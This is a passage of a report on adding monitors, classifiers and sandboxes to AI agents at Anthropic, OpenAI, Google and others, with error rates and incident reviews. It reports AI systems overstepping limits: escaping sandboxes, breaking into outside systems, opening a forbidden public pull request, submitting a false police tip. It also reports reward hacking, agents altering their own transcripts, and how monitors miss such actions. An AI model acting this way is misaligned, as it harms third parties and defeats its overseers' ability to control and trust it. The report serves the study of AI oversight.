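Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also read the explanations and results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

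The drawback is that the classifier has no record of where the agent got its information. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or invented it. But the classifier doesn't rely on the agent's chain of thought, so it should keep working with a future model that writes down less of its reasoning.

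### How well the classifier works

Anthropic published three tests of auto mode in March. The reasoning step greatly changed the results of all three, but did not always improve them.

| Test | Measure | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
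| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the mistaken blocks but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

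The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. With about nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

As with Ge's judges, most blocks could still be mistakes. If one action in a thousand were harmful, auto mode would make about five mistaken blocks for every correct one. This is tolerable mainly because a blocked agent can try something else and continue. Mistaken blocks also make some customer reports hard to interpret. Gusto, a payroll company, found at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would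 contain a mistaken block.

An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had much worse results. It used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. On cleanup tasks, the agent often edited the underlying files to get the same effect when the usual command was missing, and auto mode let through 93% of the unauthorised actions.

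An agent can take a dangerous action by editing files inside the project folder, even if it isn't trying to evade review. The rule for project edits allows this because it is based on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the command line or leave the folder. Sending every edit to the classifier would have solved only part of the problem, since the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so Ji and colleagues don't regard their figures as contradicting Anthropic's. But the figures do suggest that a low error rate on ordinary work is a poor guide to performance when permission is hardest to judge.

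### Comparing the classifier with the people it replaced

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research firm run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

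| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Keeping the human as a second reviewer would have added little in this setting, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

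The gap is large enough that approval prompts are hard to defend as a safeguard for long sessions. However, the study probably overstates the gap for an engineer working on a live system, because its testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier better than the ambiguous requests Ji and colleagues used. The study did not measure how often either reviewer blocked harmless commands.

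Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

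This comparison is closer to ordinary use, but users chose their own mode. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, the manually approved sessions contain riskier work, and auto mode looks safer than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could mislead if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

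In another test, by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what such a check can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time in Auto-review, a permission mode in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

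Simon Willison agrees that people who click through endless prompts don't provide much safety, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent tests. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. If the download program is malicious, the agent issues a routine-looking command for a task the user did request. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

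### Old settings that worked against the new check

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Replacing the approval prompt with the classifier had been straightforward, but users had spent months adjusting their settings to avoid that prompt.

By June, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule that automatically approves certain shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed every program written in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same freedom. These broad rules were convenient when a user was watching the screen, but in auto mode they would have let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

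Anthropic responded by making auto mode ignore the broad rules and restore them when the user switches to another mode, without changing anyone's settings file. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete. Narrow rules remain in force, so a command that the user approved for running tests can still run with an argument nobody anticipated. A later version added an option, off by default, to send every shell command to the classifier. This closes that gap but makes each command wait for a decision.

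Users who had already chosen a different starting mode were asked once whether to switch to auto mode, and those who declined kept their existing setting. This respects the customer's choice, but the people who had turned off all checks had the most to gain from auto mode, and some of them presumably declined.

Customers who customise the rules can also miss new protections. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* records that one version began to block deleting files by pattern from shared temporary folders, and a slightly later one began to block removing tests that guard security features. A customer's own list receives such updates only if it contains a marker that inserts the built-in rules. Without the marker, the customer's list replaces the built-in one.

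Claude Code used to read auto mode settings from one of the files in a project's folder, so a project downloaded from a stranger could, in principle, come with its own permissions. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from reading these settings from that file in a later version, and users who had put legitimate settings there had to move them.

### What the user had known and the classifier did not

A classifier that approves or rejects an agent's actions doesn't have the same information as a user. An engineer asked to approve publishing some code usually knows whether the repository is public, which servers belong to the company and who owns each branch. The approval prompt didn't include these facts because the engineer didn't need to be told. When Anthropic replaced the person with a classifier, it had to supply this knowledge another way.

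Apollo Research, a firm that studies AI deception and other risks, inserted attacks into real coding sessions and found that auto mode missed some of them. Anthropic responded mainly by giving auto mode's classifier more context. The classifier now receives information about which files have changed before a command that might discard unsaved work. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Apollo then tried a new set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

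The customer has to supply other facts. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it as trusted, so it blocks a push to the company's other repositories until someone lists them. Customers can write these entries in ordinary English, or Claude Code can draft them from project files and the commands in recent sessions. Auto mode works without this setup, but like the sandbox, it needs configuring to fit the customer's systems.

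Keeping tool results away from the classifier makes this harder. If the agent runs a command that shows a repository to be public, the classifier receives the command but not its output, and the user may have to state the fact in a message. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* now describes a way for a hook to annotate a result for the classifier. Customers can use this to pass the classifier facts they choose, but a careless hook that copied in text from a web page would expose the classifier to the kind of content Anthropic had kept from it.

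Work passed between agents needed its own checks. When Claude Code gives part of a job to a subagent, the lead agent's instruction appears to the subagent as a message from its user. A classifier watching only the subagent would treat the work as authorised by a person. This resembles the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents running CaMeL. Auto mode therefore reviews the job before handing it over, while it is still clear that the job came from the lead agent. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case something the subagent read hijacked it, and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem. Several months after launch, Anthropic added a review of each message between agents.

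### Extending the check to the rest of the product

When auto mode launched, Willison noted, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if the session used another model, which kept the check separate from the agent it checked. But auto mode still works only in sessions with fairly recent models, and customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services got it later and with fewer supported models. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12. Scripted runs, agents built with Anthropic's development kit and a configuration for American health-privacy law still started in manual mode.

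New features can also change what the check has to review. In November, Anthropic introduced an experimental option called Code Mode. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* explains that Claude normally requests one tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. In Code Mode, it writes a short program that makes several tool calls, some at the same time, and passes results between them. A harness that reviews each request from the model then receives a whole program at once. InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) reports that the feature came with changes to how auto mode and hooks review those calls.

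Mods, a type of add-on, raise a related problem because they can loosen control as well as add safeguards. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript* describes them as small functions that can block risky commands or replace built-in features, so a customer can use one to add a safeguard that Anthropic never planned. One strict mode, meant for scripts, refuses anything not approved in advance, but the December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes that an installed mod can still approve some calls in that mode. With each new feature, a vendor therefore has to re-examine whether its checks meet Anderson's requirement of covering every action.

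### Chrome's older boundaries

Google faced a similar problem when it gave its Chrome browser an agent that can click, type and move between websites. It designed most of the safeguards before the agent's general release, so it was mainly adding an agent with safeguards to a browser that billions of people already used, rather than adding safeguards to a working agent.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action after the agent plans it. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw web content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the agent must plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Google and Anthropic thus have much the same safeguard, a check on the proposed action that hostile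 text can't reach directly.

Chrome had an advantage over Claude Code because browsers have long divided the web into origins, which are roughly individual websites, and prevented pages from one origin from reading another origin's data. Chrome also runs different sites in separate processes, a protection called site isolation. An agent that moves freely between sites could defeat both protections, for example by reading a user's email on one page and typing it into a form on another.

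Google gave each task two lists of origins, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to collect a recipe's ingredients from a cooking site and order them from a supermarket, the cooking site goes on the read-only list and the supermarket on the other. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate function that receives no untrusted content determines whether the site is relevant. Chrome can also withhold parts of a page that come from unlisted origins, such as advertisements, so the agent never reads any instructions hidden in them.

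The browser can enforce these lists exactly, because it has recorded the origin of each piece of a page for years, for a different purpose. A shell command has no comparable label, so Claude Code's users have to describe in English what belongs to their company. A new safeguard takes much less work to add if it can build on a boundary the product already enforces well.

Even so, Google started with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent may act. Parker explains that it was hard to find the right balance before Google saw how the limits affected real tasks. This fits Collingridge's advice to choose measures whose errors are easy to correct, and Chrome's automatic updates let Google make corrections quickly.

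Restricting origins doesn't stop an attack within a permitted site. If a planted review on a shop's page leads the agent to pick a more expensive shirt, the purchase happens on an approved site and seems to serve the user's goal, so the critic may allow it too. Chrome therefore also has the agent ask the user before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. These requests should be much rarer than Claude Code's old prompts, so users are more likely to read them.

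In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the same three protections: the critic, the limits on origins and the human confirmations. Google has not published error rates like Anthropic's for any of them, so readers can compare the two products' designs but not their results.

### What a wrapper can see

Companies that didn't build their agent's harness often use a wrapper, which is code placed around the agent. According to Microsoft's *Guide* to its open-source governance toolkit, a developer can add safety rules to an existing agent in ten minutes with about ten lines of code. Without changing the agent's own code, the developer installs the toolkit, writes a list of forbidden patterns and runs each request through a check before passing it to the agent.

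In the guide's example, the forbidden patterns include "DROP TABLE", a database command that deletes a table and all its data. If a user types that command, the wrapper blocks it and logs the blocked request. Customers also get a rules file that a security team can review and edit without changing the program. Adding these safeguards is worth ten minutes of work for an agent that had no rules or records.

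But the example checks only the text that goes into the agent. Suppose a user writes "remove the customer data we no longer need". The wrapper allows this because it contains no forbidden pattern. The agent then classifies an entire table as out of date and issues the command to delete it. That command never passes through the wrapper, which is inactive until the agent finishes. An injected instruction in a web page would also get past the wrapper, since the agent reads the page after the check. The record would show only an ordinary request marked as allowed, which would be little help in investigating the deletion.

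The same rule also blocks harmless requests. If a user asked what "DROP TABLE" does, the agent would refuse to explain, because the rule checks the words in a request rather than the agent's actions.

Most of these problems come from where the check is placed, so better patterns wouldn't fix them. A developer who can change the code that runs the tools could apply the same rules to each command just before it runs. The word match would still be crude, but it would at least check the agent's actions. If the agent comes from a vendor and has no hooks, the customer may be able to add checks only to its inputs and outputs.

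Safeguards can also be added to an agent's connections to outside services. Gusto routes its agents' traffic with Model Context Protocol tools through a proxy, an intermediate program that inspects requests and restricts what each tool may do. The proxy can check actual tool calls regardless of what the agent's vendor provides, but it can't check commands that the agent runs directly on an employee's computer. Gusto relies on auto mode for those commands, so its protection depends on access to both the tool traffic and the local commands.

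## How AI laboratories added monitoring and containment to their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train new models. Each company controls every layer of its agents, so if adding monitoring and containment later is slow or leaves gaps even for them, other companies should expect at least as much trouble.

Both companies published detailed accounts of such additions in 2026. These accounts are good evidence of what the companies changed and which events prompted the changes. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the agents became, because they are self-reports and none compares deployed agents that received a new safeguard with similar agents that did not.

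| Case (2026) | Already in place | Added | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Records of internal coding sessions | A monitor that reads nearly all of them | Five months in use by then | None published |
| OpenAI, July | Checks on single actions | A monitor of whole sessions, new tests, further training | Length of the pause not published | Employees lost the model during the pause |
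| OpenAI, September and October | The internal monitor | Monitoring of customers' tool use and of training runs | About five to seven months after the March report | "Significant compute cost" |
| Anthropic, April | Automated review of training environments | One specification and a new review process | About a month | No changes to those environments meanwhile |
| Anthropic, April to early summer | Company security that lagged behind agent use | Blocked outbound traffic, tighter isolation, fewer standing permissions | Two to three months for most teams | About 150 product engineers, most new features on hold |
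| Anthropic, August | Sandbox settings, reviews of a sample afterwards | A classifier that blocks actions in test environments | About a month | Paused evaluations and some paused training |
| Anthropic, October | Monitoring not yet shown to be reliable on the live web | No live internet in internal evaluations | No end date | Tests that need the live web |

### A monitor on a shared path

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including its tool calls and chain of thought. Serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions had set off a moderate alert, many of them during OpenAI's own tests,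 and no real session had set off the highest-level alert.

A monitor like this is fairly easy to add because it needs only the record of a session. OpenAI didn't have to redesign the agents, and it can replace the monitor when it has a better one. OpenAI also uses older models to monitor the same sessions, which may help if the newest model tends to overlook misbehaviour by agents built on it.

However, a monitor can only check the records that reach it. OpenAI's monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from bespoke or local setups. If an engineer runs an agent from a private script, for instance, its records may never reach the monitor. Coverage was high in large part because OpenAI had already decided, for reasons that had little to do with the monitor, to have nearly everyone's agents use the same path.

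The missing 0.1% of 20 million sessions amounts to 20,000 sessions. These are unlikely to be typical, because people who build their own setups are often trying something new. The percentage also covered only coding traffic, so it did not measure how well OpenAI was monitoring its evaluations or training runs, which turned out to matter more.

OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and some that they had not. This suggests that the monitor catches obvious misbehaviour, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't give a false-negative rate. The monitor also worked only after the fact, so it could help staff investigate a harmful action but not stop it.

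### From single actions to whole sessions

Later that spring, OpenAI had to withdraw a model from use by its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the general-purpose model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and which disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox limit, but this one often kept trying.

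In one internal OpenAI test, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public pull request. After an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and opened the pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but better containment could not undo the disclosure because other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it.

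OpenAI's existing controls evaluated each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and prompting the user about sensitive ones. This works reasonably well for a session of ten actions, but a model that works for days can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. A check that doesn't take earlier steps into account can't detect this.

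OpenAI paused access to the model and then made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, after finding that its models got worse at this as sessions grew.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.
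- It made sessions easier for users to inspect.

The new monitor needs more from the harness than the March monitor did. The harness has to supply the record while the session is still running, pause a long job without losing the work, and show the user enough to make a decision. The retrofit also changed the model's weights, because a monitor can catch an agent that has forgotten an instruction, but only training makes the agent forget less often.

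To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a shared machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. Severity ratings would measure a monitor better if they were based on what a command would have done, because the actual damage depends partly on luck.

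The replay is useful because it used real failures. But the model's behavior varies between runs, and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation perfectly, so some runs may have gone better by chance. OpenAI had also changed the training and the monitor at about the same time, and published no figures that separate the effects of the two changes.

By July 20 the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI knew of no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. The company did not quantify the disruption from the pause, but thezvi's blog post *openai shares some alignment problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who said that taking down "a well loved system" had slowed internal work. The post also warns that repeated small fixes are dangerous if each one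 removes a symptom without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI's work on forgotten instructions was an attempt to fix an underlying cause, but tests built from past incidents can easily end up covering only symptoms.

### Extending the monitor to training and customers

In July, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The report estimates that the monitoring system OpenAI had by then deployed, which was not running on the benchmark, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

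This is OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight. OpenAI had shown months earlier that it could monitor coding agents at scale, but nobody had connected such a monitor to the work where agents were practising attacks. If the estimate is right, this gap was a large part of the problem. A company can have a good monitor and still fail Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor, which is that it run on every access.

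The repairs interrupted OpenAI's model training. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted by thezvi in August, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were ready. The two-week pause probably cost OpenAI far more than the salaries of the people who wrote the monitor.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it extended monitoring to every customer session in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this system as parallel to the company's internal monitoring and notes its "significant compute cost", without giving a number. It also lists internal changes, including stricter isolation, monitoring of full sessions for Astra and similar models, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. This last change moved a check ahead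 of the point at which the long-running model had caused trouble.

Some arithmetic shows why monitoring whole sessions can be expensive. Suppose a session has n steps and each adds t tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes n × t tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each step processes:

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2

If a session has 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads it once at the end processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole session so far after every step processes about 5 million, or 50 times as many. Developers can avoid most of the extra computation by reusing earlier results or by running the monitor only every tenth step, but running it less often gives a harmful sequence more time to finish. Monitoring after the session therefore takes less computation and is also easier to add, while a company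 that wants to stop harm in progress has to run the extra computation on every session.

By late October, OpenAI had arranged its internal monitoring in layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes first, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a response by people. Anthropic similarly places a probe in front of a classifier. OpenAI now also monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as Astra. Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's monitors and reported gaps, some of which the company has since closed.

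Alert counts are hard to compare between models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this, together with other tests, as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be right. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would raise fewer flags even if behaviour had stayed the same. Separating the two explanations would require judging the sessions by the agents' actions alone, without using their reasoning.

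### Rebuilding the environments used in training

Anthropic's largest retrofit of the spring was to the software that trains its models. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a practice task with its tools and a program that scores the result. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model can earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that practises in many faulty environments may learn to look for loopholes elsewhere.

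Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an early example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. Saved copies let a developer undo a learned behavior without finding it in the weights. Because staff noticed early, Anthropic lost only three days of training. It did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, when going back would have meant losing much more.

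Anthropic already had an automated review of all its environments before and during training runs. By spring the review could not keep up with the number of new environments, partly because a person had to decide each flagged case. The company also traced several faults to misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time. One of these faults had accidentally allowed the model's chain of thought to be graded during training.

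In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. One group rebuilt the shared software while environment owners tested and repaired their own environments. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, and each repaired environment needs a new certificate before it can enter another training run.

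The specification is an interface in the design-theory sense, and it probably makes later safeguards easier to add. If every environment reports its score and handles the model's reasoning in the same form, engineers can write a new check once and run it on all of them. Otherwise, they have to adapt the check to each environment or leave some without it. Anthropic could have written the specification much earlier, when it had fewer environments to convert, but it would have known less about what the specification needed to prevent.

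Human review remained the weakest part of the process after the rebuilding. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. This is much the same problem as users approving Claude Code's prompts without reading them. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the faulty environments to find out what they could do. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to finish its task. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not behave as badly. This is one of the few real comparisons in either company's accounts, and it supports the decision to stop and repair. But it can't measure the benefit of the April freeze, because an ordinary training run mixes faulty environments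 with many more sound ones.

### The evaluations that the new safeguards missed

Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, shifted some researchers from model training to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had done so by early summer. If the engineers stayed for two to three months, their work amounts to roughly 25 to 38 engineer-years, though only part of it went to containing agents.

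Much of the work strengthened boundaries that any later safeguard could use. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights and customer data. Its most autonomous internal agents ran in sandboxes or under auto mode. A monitor also checked internal coding sessions after they ended.

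The effort to add monitoring and containment largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts later. In July, it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake by the partner had left the connection open.

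Anthropic had also switched off some of its own safeguards. Its released models come with classifiers that block cyberattacks, but it removes them for these tests so that the results reflect what the model can do. It later found that the classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported. When engineers can add a safeguard without changing the model, they can also remove it that way. Anthropic had a sensible reason to remove the classifiers, but without them the environment's configuration was almost the only barrier, and nobody had added another to compensate.

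Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30 and had new safeguards running by August 31. The main one is a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It paused such tests during the move, briefly for internal ones and longer for those with outside partners.

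Adapting the classifier to reinforcement learning took more work than using it in tests. A model's weights don't change during a test, so it learns nothing when the classifier stops it. In training, the model learns from how each attempt turns out, so being stopped could teach it to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier to reduce this risk and kept higher-risk environments paused for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still waiting for a manual review or an updated version. The difficulty of adding a check can therefore depend on which part of the system it is added to.

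Anthropic had less control over tests run by outside partners, who use their own harnesses and sandboxes, so it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The sandbox should connect only to the model, with the access keys kept outside, and the partner should verify this before each evaluation. The partner should also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents tend to look for other routes when it doesn't. A monitor should be able to end a run that leaves its permitted scope.

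One practice requires only a sentence in the prompt, which should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." If a misconfigured sandbox allows internet access, the second wording becomes false and the model has to work out what to believe. The first still applies, though it is a weak safeguard alone because the model may ignore it.

### Searching old sessions with new detectors

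Anthropic found the incidents because it had kept transcripts of past sessions. Stored transcripts let a company run a new detector on sessions that ended before anyone had thought of it. The company can't prevent harm that has already happened, but it can learn who needs to be told and whether a known incident was the only one.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for the relevant records, but the search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus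 4.6.

The mistake was in choosing which records to examine, so a better detector alone would not have helped. The mistake was hard to avoid here because the obvious way to find sessions with internet access is to check each environment's settings. Anthropic and its partner had believed the environments were closed, so labels based on the intended settings would have been wrong for the sessions that mattered. Records of the network traffic would have been more useful.

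Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments and the logs of subagents. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts, such as web addresses and the public numerical addresses of computers. It picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
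2. Claude then read those 9.2 million for signs of harm.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The four involved seven sessions in total. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find those seven, which is Ge's problem with rare attacks on a very large scale. The negative result also depends on both stages working, since a session that left no recognisable trace of internet access would never have reached the second stage.

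Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search. If transcripts averaged 20,000 tokens, for example, Claude would have had to read about 184 billion tokens in the second stage, or about 52 times as many without the first stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search this large, and that duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A smaller company can still keep its transcripts in one searchable format, which costs little at the time. Doing this later is nearly impossible for records the company never saved.

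Anthropic also tested its monitors on the same transcripts of real failures. The new blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours, and the classifiers from auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents. A newer monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. This result supports the decision to withhold an agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. But four incidents are a small sample, and Anthropic built some of these monitors after it knew what had happened.

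Transcripts are more useful if the company has also kept the model. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After these experiments, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, so fixing the sandbox would not be enough.

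The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not do the same. According to Henry, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Like OpenClaw's log, such transcripts are a poor basis for any later detector because agents can change them.

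### Switching off the internet

In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around limits on access to data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic knew of only minimal real-world effects.

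Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

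The classifier that Anthropic built in August was designed to detect escapes and unauthorized internet access, but this model had permission to use the web and used it badly. Anthropic could have added forms to the list of forbidden actions, but the next case would probably have involved another action missing from the list.

Anthropic instead turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reported. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these." This is the crudest safeguard in either company's accounts, and in some ways the most dependable, because it doesn't depend on recognising harmful actions or understanding what the model intended. A company can also apply it before developing a better safeguard.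 The spring's work on outbound traffic probably helped, since a network that blocks connections by default has fewer openings to find and close.

With live web access shut off, Anthropic now has to run its internal tests on saved or simulated pages, which may not behave like the real ones its agents will use for customers. Some failures will then appear only after release, when Anthropic has less control over what an agent can reach, so the company has good reason to treat the shutoff as temporary. To end it, Anthropic needs a monitor that can distinguish an invented police tip from an ordinary enquiry sent through the same kind of form, even though the two look almost identical as web requests.

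## How security was added to the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic could cut its own evaluations off from the internet without asking anyone else. Changing the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is harder because thousands of companies and individual programmers run the affected software. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. About a year later, it donated the protocol to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, according to the MCP blog.

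### One tool call

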